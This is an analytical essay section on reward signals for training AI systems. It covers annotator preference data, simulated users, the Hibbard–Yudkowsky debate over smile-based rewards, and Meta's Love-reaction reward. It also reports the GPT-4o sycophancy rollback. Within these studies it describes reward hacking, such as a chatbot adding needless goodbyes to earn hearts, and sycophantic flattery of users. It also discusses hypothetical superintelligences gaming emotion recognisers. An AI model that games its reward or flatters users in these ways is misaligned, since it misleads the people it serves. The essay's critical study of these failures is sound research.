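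*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes another possible way to avoid acted labels. Its emotion reward measures how closely a generated reply resembles a human one, so nobody has to label the emotion. But the reward still relies on a pretrained emotion encoder, which may have learned from acted speech.

A controlled experiment would train two otherwise identical reward models, one on acted and one on spontaneous speech, and use each to train a copy of the same policy. The same listeners would have to label both sets of recordings, or the experiment would also change what the labels describe.

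Without such an experiment, none of the failures above can be attributed to acting. Wang and colleagues describe their 10,000 utterances as human-annotated and don't say whether the speaker was acting. Their reward model started from Gao and colleagues' approach, which used more than 13,000 hours of speech from a speech-recognition corpus. Emotion2vec+ supplied the emotion labels and was itself trained partly on CREMA-D, so some influence from actors probably remains. But click artefacts could fool a recogniser trained on any kind of speech.

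Acted labels would be more likely to produce speech that is too intense or theatrical for everyday use, and these listening tests were not designed to detect that. Wang and colleagues' listeners rated how expressive the emotion was, and Li and colleagues' listeners identified which emotion they heard, so a policy that had learned to sound like a good actor would do well on both tests.

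## Preference judgements collected under artificial conditions

Many of the annotators whom chatbot developers pay to compare replies never needed an answer to the question themselves, although no one asks them to act out a preference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reproduces a typical item, in which the annotator decides which of two replies is more helpful to someone who wants interesting flavourings for beef patties. One reply suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digresses into using mayonnaise as a weapon. Annotators can judge that pair without planning to cook, but judging whether a reply about a divorce would help a stranger is much harder.

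### Who asks and who judges

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made this kind of training well known. Customers had written most of the prompts for their own purposes, and the contractors wrote others. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs and had to infer from the text alone what the customer wanted. OpenAI told the contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models. A contractor following these instructions could therefore rank the same two outputs differently at different stages. Two contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time.

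Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, also from 2022, came from crowdworkers who wrote their own messages to a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness conversations, Anthropic asked them to provoke the model into harmful replies, for instance by seeking help with a bank robbery, and to choose the more harmful one. Anthropic then reversed those choices for training.

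A crowdworker who asked for help with a robbery was acting, much like a speaker who reads a sentence angrily on request. The judgement of which reply was more harmful was still real, but people paid to imagine a criminal's request may not write what criminals write. This procedure also ties each standard to its own kind of prompt, because crowdworkers judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on provocations. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated such a split, reward models did little better than chance at applying either standard to the other kind of prompt.

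*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) changed several parts of this procedure. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, wrote their own prompts and judged the answers without guidelines on what made an answer good. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100, and continued with the highest-scoring model. PRISM also links every rating to a profile of the participant. Anthropic's data lack stable user identifiers (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*), so researchers cannot use that dataset to check whether an annotator judges similar cases alike.

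PRISM participants were crowdworkers doing a paid task. The researchers asked each of them for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. Someone asked to raise a controversial subject may not have a question they need answered. All participants spoke English, and the researchers instructed the models to keep replies under 50 words, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people judge long answers. The choice of judges also mattered, since even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's first choice against three randomly chosen rivals.

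### Answers without preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have worked hard on combining annotators' preferences without first checking that the annotators have any. They sort annotators' answers into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on some issues people who answered the same question months apart gave almost random answers.
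- A constructed preference is one that the person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. Patients and doctors may choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate". Such an answer carries some information, but it may not hold in another context.
- A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, for example when an annotator misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the reply.
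- A genuine preference is fairly stable over time and across wordings, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what the person does.

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests. Researchers can present the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two replies, or compare answers to different items that involve the same value. For repeated items on a 100-point scale, an annotator's consistency is the share of items on which the two ratings are close:

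$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{repeated items rated within 15 points}}{\text{all repeated items}}$$

An annotator who rates 20 items twice and comes within 15 points on 14 of them scores 0.70 for consistency over time. Low consistency over time suggests non-attitudes, while sensitivity to wording suggests constructed preferences. The tests cannot establish that a consistent answer measures the right thing. One annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both could pass every test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste.

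### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of very similar prompts that the same participant had rated. They report 683 pairs, of which 136 (20 percent) had scores at least 15 points apart. But the search did not require the replies to match, and the participant had rated the same reply twice in only 65 of those 136 pairs. In the other 71, the replies differed, and one may have been better.

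They also report that the median participant gave conflicting scores to 56 percent of such pairs. This figure seems to come from a wider search, described in an appendix, that found almost 44,000 pairs. Four replies to one message make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 opening messages alone could supply about 48,000. The wider search therefore probably included many pairs in which a participant was rating different models' answers to the same question, a task meant to elicit different scores.

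The clearest evidence is 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as measurement artefacts. Only one looked like a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. In one of the artefacts, the participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question.

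Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases by judging their content, since nobody asked the participants what they were thinking. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They also started from cases that were already inconsistent, so the 57 percent doesn't estimate the share of non-attitudes in PRISM.

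Some of the 44 cases may not be changes over time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two replies from the same model together, and short replies can easily be identical. Someone who had to rate two identical greetings may have given them different scores on the sliders without meaning much by it.

### Two wordings of the same request

The second data set comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Because they did not compare replies, their ratings are a kind of judgement used in AI safety, not ordinary preference data. A language model wrote the prompts in series that ran from benign to clearly harmful, and the researchers deliberately took almost two-thirds of the final set from the middle of that range.

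Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

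Across the three pairs, 71 percent of the annotators' ratings were within 15 points of each other. For the app prompts, more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating a great deal, but the changes nearly cancelled out in the average, as defenders of current practice would expect. For the reactor prompts, the changes did not cancel out, and one annotator gave 100 to one wording and 0 to the other. If the two prompts are equivalent, hiring more annotators would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

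It isn't obvious that the two prompts are equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. A layperson might reasonably imagine a saboteur behind the first and a reckless engineer behind the second. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

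In each of the other four pairs, one prompt should have been rated more harmful, but annotators rated the less harmful one higher by more than 15 points in 8 percent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a scene in which children torment a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Those scores are hard to justify on any reading of the two prompts.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

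The most striking claim in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper is that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, and moves mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. The inconsistency in this analysis is not a failure to give the same answer twice. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

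$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the annotator's ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across prompts picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for published statistics to a request for instructions. A careful annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a variance of 800. If random sets of this person's ratings have the same variance, the ratio of the two variances is 1. A second annotator gives 80 to anything that mentions self-harm and so has a ratio of 0. The second annotator is perfectly consistent by this measure, although the first paid more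 attention to the specific request in each prompt.

The measure could therefore score people who react to a topic as more consistent than people who distinguish between requests. This might explain why the more consistent annotators were also much stricter (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. It is equally possible that permissive annotators see more difference between an academic question about self-harm and a dangerous one. A direct test would have the same people rate the same prompts again some weeks later.

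The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 13 points are the difference in average rating between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To get majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. According to their appendix, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11 percent), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The reported 18.6 percent may combine the two, since their sum, 28 of 150, is close to that figure.

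A change in 11 percent of verdicts would still matter, though it should be smaller on data with fewer borderline prompts. It also makes filtering out inconsistent annotators risky. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably wouldn't remove one demographic group, but it would remove many of the people who think a borderline request is acceptable. A reward model trained on the rest would learn to be stricter, and its developer might mistake that for better data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting models.

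### What unstable choices can still reveal

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many comparisons are clear enough for annotators to have stable preferences, as with the beef patties. They also accept that someone who chooses reply A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from.

Non-attitudes, or answers from annotators who have no real view, do limited damage if they are random. Suppose annotators with a view choose A over B 75 percent of the time, and 30 percent of all answers are coin flips. A then wins 67.5 percent of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting difference between the two scores falls from 1.10 to 0.73, but A still ranks above B. The damage is worse if something irrelevant, such as the wording or the position on the screen, pushes most annotators in the same direction, because the reward model will then learn that effect as a preference.

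People are also inconsistent when they judge replies to their own questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants judged pairs of replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68 percent of the time, rising to 74 percent where they had first called one reply much better and falling to 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but users' preferences are evidently somewhat unstable. An annotator who contradicts an earlier answer may therefore be no less reliable than the user.

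The best evidence that PRISM's ratings contain real preferences comes from models trained on them. Two years after the original study, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants for the PRISM-X experiment, which had them compare four models without knowing which was which. One was a small Llama model fine-tuned on the pooled ratings, and another also learned from each participant's individual ratings. The other two were the original model and one given a written description of the participant. From the four opening replies, participants chose the individually tuned model 31.8 percent of the time, the pooled one 28.5 percent, the original 22.0 percent, and the one with the description 17.7 percent.

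Two years later, the same people preferred the models trained on the ratings, which should not have happened if most of the ratings had been noise. But the preference was partly for longer answers. The tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters and the original's 306, and much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for length. The tuned models also agreed and flattered more, and participants rated such sycophantic replies higher even at the same length. The ratings therefore measured something stable, which was partly a liking for length and flattery. A consistency test can't show whether that counts as helpfulness, which is a question of validity.

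### Judging support meant for someone else

Emotional support is hard for outsiders to judge, because the recipient of a reply knows things about its effect that nobody else does. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and language models rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another responded. In one of their four data sets, the people who shared the problems had also rated the responses on measures such as how understood or cared for they felt.

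On the six questions where the researchers could compare them, crowdworkers' ratings agreed with those of the people who had asked for support at a median weighted kappa of 0.33, a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. For experts, the median was only 0.11. The experts were more reliable judges, however, and agreed with one another at a median of 0.58 across all the questions in the study.

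The crowdworkers' advantage may be less impressive than it looks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers and recipients may both give generous ratings out of politeness, which would make their scores similar even if they noticed different things. Recipients can also misjudge a reply, since one that feels comforting may contain bad advice. But if a developer wants to know whether a reply made the recipient feel understood, neither group of outside judges is a good substitute for asking the recipient.

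In four experiments reported in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people read about other people's experiences and preferred AI replies to human ones, including replies from trained crisis responders. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that later studies found the same preference among recipients, and cites a meta-analysis that put the advantage of AI in short empathic replies at 0.55 standard deviations. Third parties may therefore be able to tell which of two systems people will rate higher on average, while often being wrong about individual replies to individual people, which are what a reward model has to score.

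Outside judges may also have trouble separating one quality from another. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had 124 crowdworkers read 200 conversations with recommender systems and rate them on 18 dimensions, such as trust and rapport. The ratings on many of these dimensions reflected a single impression of quality, much as the schoolchildren in Campbell and Fiske's 1934 example gave similar ratings for courtesy and honesty. Separate reward models trained on such ratings may all learn nearly the same thing.

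Ratings can also differ from choices. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people who rated AI replies higher still tended to choose a human when deciding whom to hear from. A reward model trained on the ratings would not learn this preference for humans.

### Simulated users

A cheaper alternative is to have a language model play the user. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and descriptions of their values and of how they wanted an AI to behave, then had it rank the same four models. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40.1 percent of the time when it read the participant's actual conversations, and 32.3 percent of the time when it held its own conversations in the participant's place. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations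 agreed on the favourite 68.8 percent of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100 percent.

The simulated users reproduced the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. High correlations are easier to get with only four models, though, and one of the two simulations put the top two in the wrong order. Still, a substitute judge again seems able to match average preferences while misjudging most individuals.

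The simulations also had biases that the people lacked. In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked whichever model came first best 44.9 percent of the time and whichever came last best only 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 24.1 and 28.6 percent for people. The simulated users also flattered the models and agreed with them far more than real users did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found similar problems. The simulators were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback, and AI agents completed more tasks with them than with real users.

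GPT-4o is now an old model, and a prompt is a crude way to imitate someone. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators match real users' ratings better than prompted simulators do. But more information about the user doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model judge that could read a user's stored memories predicted only 59.6 percent of the user's clear preferences. It also favoured memory-based replies more often than the users did.

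### The comparison with acted emotion

Annotated preferences resemble acted emotions in several respects:

| | Acted emotion | Annotated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The researcher names an emotion, which usually becomes the label. | The developer names a standard, such as "helpful", and the annotator's choice becomes the label. |
| Stakes | The speaker has no reason to be angry, and nothing depends on how the other person reacts. | The annotator often doesn't need the answer and won't have to live with it. |
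| Selection by agreement | Raters agree most on prototypical expressions, so filtering removes subtle and mixed ones. | Annotators agree most on clear comparisons, so filtering removes contested ones. |
| Invariance | The same score can mean different degrees of joy in two cultures. | The same choice can mean "more informative" to one annotator and "kinder" to another. |

Preference data and acted speech are most alike in how examples are selected. Li and colleagues complain that data sets for AI safety contain too many extreme cases, such as graphic violence and harmless requests, and too few of the borderline cases where systems are most likely to fail. A corpus of shouting and neutral speech also lacks borderline cases, and a classifier trained on either kind of data will look more accurate than it is.

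An actor's label records what a researcher chose in advance, whereas a preference label records an annotator's choice between two replies, which the developer doesn't know beforehand. That choice is a real judgement, even if the annotator made it quickly or on behalf of someone else. Annotators are therefore more like the students who watched the actors in IEMOCAP and decided what they saw than like the actors themselves. The main doubt about the students' labels, which also applies to preference data, is whether other people, in other circumstances, would have judged the same way.

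Non-attitudes come closest to a performance, since annotators with no opinion give a preference because the task demands one. But while an actor told to sound angry tends to push the recording towards the prototype of anger, an annotator told to choose a reply isn't told which one to pick. The annotator may pick at random or rely on something superficial such as length, and only the second habit teaches the reward model something false.

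For many tasks, it hardly matters that annotators don't need the reply themselves. A programmer can test whether code works without having any use for it, and a wrong date is wrong for every reader. The artificial conditions matter more when the quality of a reply depends on who asked, as with comfort or personal advice.

Preference data are also easier to renew than acted labels, because annotators can judge any reply a chatbot writes, including strange ones it learned to write only during training. Developers can collect new judgements where the old reward model has become unreliable, and they can ask the people who sent the prompts.

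## Real people's reactions as the reward

Chatbot users react to replies without anyone asking them to act or to judge for someone else. They smile, press a thumbs-up button, or close the app and never come back. A reward based on these reactions needs no actors, and the person who reacts is usually the person who asked the question. But developers still have to decide what a reaction means, and a system trained to get more of those reactions may learn to do so without pleasing the user. Two AI researchers argued about this years before anyone built such a reward.

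### Smiles as a reward

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) wanted to make superintelligent machines safe. He thought laws of robotics would always be too ambiguous, so he proposed giving the machines emotions instead. Developers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this emotion recogniser into more intelligent machines, where it would act as a reward model, and the machines would learn to do whatever makes people happy. Liu and colleagues built something similar for speech twenty years later, but their recogniser scored the machine's voice instead of the user's reactions.

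Hibbard already saw that maximising a single number could be dangerous, because a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die. He suggested basing the reward on a mother's love for her children, since she values each child and gives the most attention to those who need it. He also wanted to reward predicted future happiness, health and wealth.

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that a machine could satisfy this reward with a euphoria drug or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. He argued that the design would appear to work until the machine was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard (2003) replied on a mailing list that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work, and would promote those. He wrote that the happy sound of his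 wife's voice was a simple reward for him too, and that it had never made him want to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Yudkowsky repeated the objection in a 2006 draft of a book chapter, asking whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, recognisers would be more accurate than people and would not be fooled by such pictures. He also called the scenario contradictory, because the machine would be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face.

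There is no contradiction if the recogniser and the machine it rewards are separate, as they were in the 2001 proposal. The more intelligent machine may be able to tell that a drawing is not a person, but it still gets the reward if the simpler recogniser gives the drawing a high score. The mouth clicks that Wang and colleagues heard in synthetic speech are a small example, since the speech system received its reward whether or not it could tell a click from an emotion.

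By 2006 Hibbard had given up hard-wiring. In his newer design, one part of the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, while another part learned how to make people happy. Yudkowsky (2006) thought this design had a similar problem, because a machine could also produce signs of agreement, for instance with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

### How a category extends to new cases

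Yudkowsky's main answer to the point about accuracy was that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would want. Suppose the training data contains three human smiles labelled positive, and dogs, cats, boats and cars labelled negative. If the machine later encounters a molecular smiley face, it can easily detect that this differs from a human smile, but that doesn't determine the label. All the training data fits both a rule that counts the smiley as a smile and a rule that doesn't.

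Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories*, published on the website Read the Sequences, uses numbers to argue that labeled examples leave many possible rules open. In a smaller example, four black-or-white pixels make 16 possible images, which can be sorted into smiles and non-smiles in 65,536 ways. If someone labels ten of the images, 64 of those ways still agree with every label. For black-or-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible images alone has almost 20,000 digits, so any realistic set of examples leaves an enormous number of rules open. The rule a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data. More computing power doesn't help by itself. Yudkowsky (2006) argued that even a neural network the size of a galaxy could learn the same wrong rule if it learned from the same examples in the same way.

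Hibbard (2006) replied that people face the same problem and still agree almost unanimously on what counts as a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. This is a better answer than the one about accuracy, and later experience supports part of it, since today's chatbots readily explain that a microscopic smiley face is not a happy person. Many possible rules fit the same examples, so examples alone don't determine which rule a learner will choose, but this doesn't show that it will usually choose a bad one.

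However, optimisation can still exploit the rare cases that a recogniser gets wrong. Yudkowsky also doubted that people could correct the errors in time. While the machine is too weak to make molecular smileys, nobody has reason to tell it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the reward from a vast number of them would far outweigh its programmers' frowns.

### A smile is not happiness

The second objection would apply even if the recogniser classified every face exactly as people do. *Magical Categories* describes a machine that learns precisely which human expressions count as smiles, then surgically fixes people's faces into permanent smiles. The recogniser correctly classifies those faces as smiling, but it measures the wrong construct, so better training examples of smiles would not help.

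Hibbard proposed rewarding "long-term life satisfaction" instead of immediate pleasure. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, objected that a machine could leave people's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that nobody would recognise such a person as satisfied with life. He argued that people look for signs such as physical activity, friends, love and meaningful work, and that the machine would learn to do the same. Powell wanted the machine to give weight to what people say they want, and Hibbard replied that what people say is part of how they express their emotions.

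Life satisfaction is a better target than smiling, but Hibbard later found a fault in it. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledged that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, though he still rejected the smiley-face argument. His own objection is in some ways more serious because it applies even to a perfect measure. The modified people might really be satisfied, so the recogniser's high scores would be correct. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed judging outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If present people judge future outcomes, a machine gains nothing by making future people easier to satisfy.

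Current chatbots can change users' reactions without helping them, by flattering them, cheering them up or encouraging them to come back.

### Hume AI's claims

Hume AI, an emotion-recognition company, has described a goal close to Hibbard's. In 2024 it released a voice interface that it said was the first trained to produce responses "optimized for user satisfaction over time". According to Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we’re sad or happy are coming*, Hume's founder, Alan Cowen, complained that superficial and error-prone human ratings guide current AI systems. Hume's AI would instead learn "directly from proxies of human happiness". Cowen also led the study of American and Japanese reactions to videos, in which a single viewer's face only weakly predicted the average feelings. A reward based on one user's face would therefore probably be very noisy.

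Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* describes a different kind of reward, from a model trained to predict many people's ratings of recordings. Hume AI argues that this reward must use audio instead of transcripts, because much of what matters is in the voice. It also argues that the reward must be separate from the one for completing the task. Otherwise a system could score well by rushing an upset customer through a booking, or by being warm and never making the booking. Both requirements are sensible, but outside raters label the emotion they perceive, as they do for IEMOCAP or MSP-Podcast, so the reward doesn't measure the customer's own happiness.

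Both statements are a company's claims about its own product, and neither comes with evidence. Cowen's remarks don't specify which proxies of happiness the system uses. The article on rewards gives no error rates, figures for agreement between raters, or results from a model trained on the reward. It ends by inviting developers of voice models to get in touch. An outsider can't tell from this whether the reward improves anyone's experience or how a policy might exploit it.

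### Meta's Love reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot to receive more "Love" reactions. Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a message to choose this reaction, which they do for about 0.1 percent of messages. It is most common in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often send it as they end a conversation.

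The researchers collected a million examples, each containing a reply, up to ten turns of earlier conversation and whether the user sent a heart. They chose the examples so that 10 percent had hearts. They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability of a heart. On 5,000 later conversations, the model achieved an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it would score a randomly chosen reply with a heart above one without a heart 85 percent of the time.

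Han and colleagues then tested whether the scores could predict how users would respond to a new chatbot. They had ten earlier versions answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. With ten versions, a 95 percent interval would run from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, so the scores were clearly useful for this purpose.

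Next they trained three versions of a larger chatbot. All of them had a reward for helpfulness, learned from annotators' preferences, and one for safety. The Love reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
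| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The last three rows come from tests on fixed sets of prompts. Hearts increased by 9.7 percent with the moderate version (95 percent interval about 1 to 19 percent) and by 28 percent with the aggressive one (about 19 to 37 percent). These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

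Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. These percentages don't mean much, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and 16 percent makes the loss sound larger than it is. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 56 percent that annotators will prefer the baseline's reply. For the moderate version, the probability is 52 percent.

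Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both optimised versions, probably because users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even when it should refuse. The researchers tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this made little difference, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

The optimised chatbots became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version overused closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye every time. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version and classified it as free of visible reward hacking, but its replies contained "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline's.

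### Why good predictions did not prevent the goodbyes

The correlation of 0.95 showed that the scores tracked ordinary differences between chatbots, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher score means a better chatbot. None of the ten earlier versions had trained on the Love reward, so training had not pushed them to exploit it. The test therefore gave little evidence about a chatbot trained to raise the scores.

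The test also compared the scores only with hearts. The reward model still predicted hearts fairly well during optimisation. Its average score rose by 18 percent for the moderate version and 33 percent for the aggressive one, while hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 percent. A developer who approved new chatbots on this score alone would therefore have chosen the aggressive version, despite its needless goodbyes and lower helpfulness. Han and colleagues recommend combining the score with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone.

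The goodbyes are probably a case of causal Goodhart, in which a correlation is mistaken for a cause. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. But a user who is leaving after a pleasant conversation may well send a heart for the whole conversation, and the chatbot says goodbye because the user is leaving. If so, saying goodbye to someone who wants to keep talking would not earn the same reaction.

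However, goodbyes can't explain much of the 28 percent increase in hearts. Even if each additional "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, the increase from 0.72 to 2.8 percent of replies would raise the number of hearts by only about 2 percent. Longer replies don't explain the rest, because the average length hardly changed. The more cheerful tone is the obvious candidate, especially since the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

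It is harder to say whether the cheerful tone is reward hacking. Someone who wants comfort may be better off with a warmer reply. But someone describing a bad relationship may also send a heart to a chatbot that offers encouragement when a difficult question would have been more useful. The heart is a sincere, spontaneous reaction in both cases, so it doesn't show whether warmth was the more useful reply.

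### Retention as evidence of benefit

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. A 10-percentage-point higher share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8 percent higher odds of retention, compared with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down.

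This is weak support for the reward even if retention is the goal. Ten percentage points is a huge difference when users send hearts to only 0.1 percent of messages, and the aggressive version added only 0.028 points. If hearts caused retention and the relation held for such small changes, that increase would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02 percent. Hearts probably don't cause much retention, because people who already like chatbots are likely both to send hearts and to come back. The researchers controlled for how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images on the first day, but those controls can't remove every difference in enthusiasm.

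Retention is also a doubtful measure of benefit. A user who gets good advice about a leaking tap may have no reason to return within two weeks, while a lonely user may return every day and see friends less often. Meta has good reason to measure retention, since it is valuable to a company that wants an active user base. But to know whether users benefit, Meta would need other evidence, such as whether the advice worked or what users think of the conversation a month later. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy and say they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

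### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

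The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

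OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, and the same ratings had just become part of the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them, and the flattery will then look like an improvement in a test of their approval. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the agreement between reward and test is closer to reliability than to validity. The expert testers' impressions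 were vaguer, but they came from a different method and were more informative.

The PRISM-X results support the idea that users reward flattery. The participants who rated sycophantic replies higher were judging their own conversations, so the problem can't come only from using annotators as stand-ins for users.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Hibbard had made the same change to his proposal twenty years earlier. OpenAI did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts. A heart is attached to one message, but a user who is glad a month later to have used a chatbot may have read hundreds of replies, and the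 developer has to work out which of them helped.

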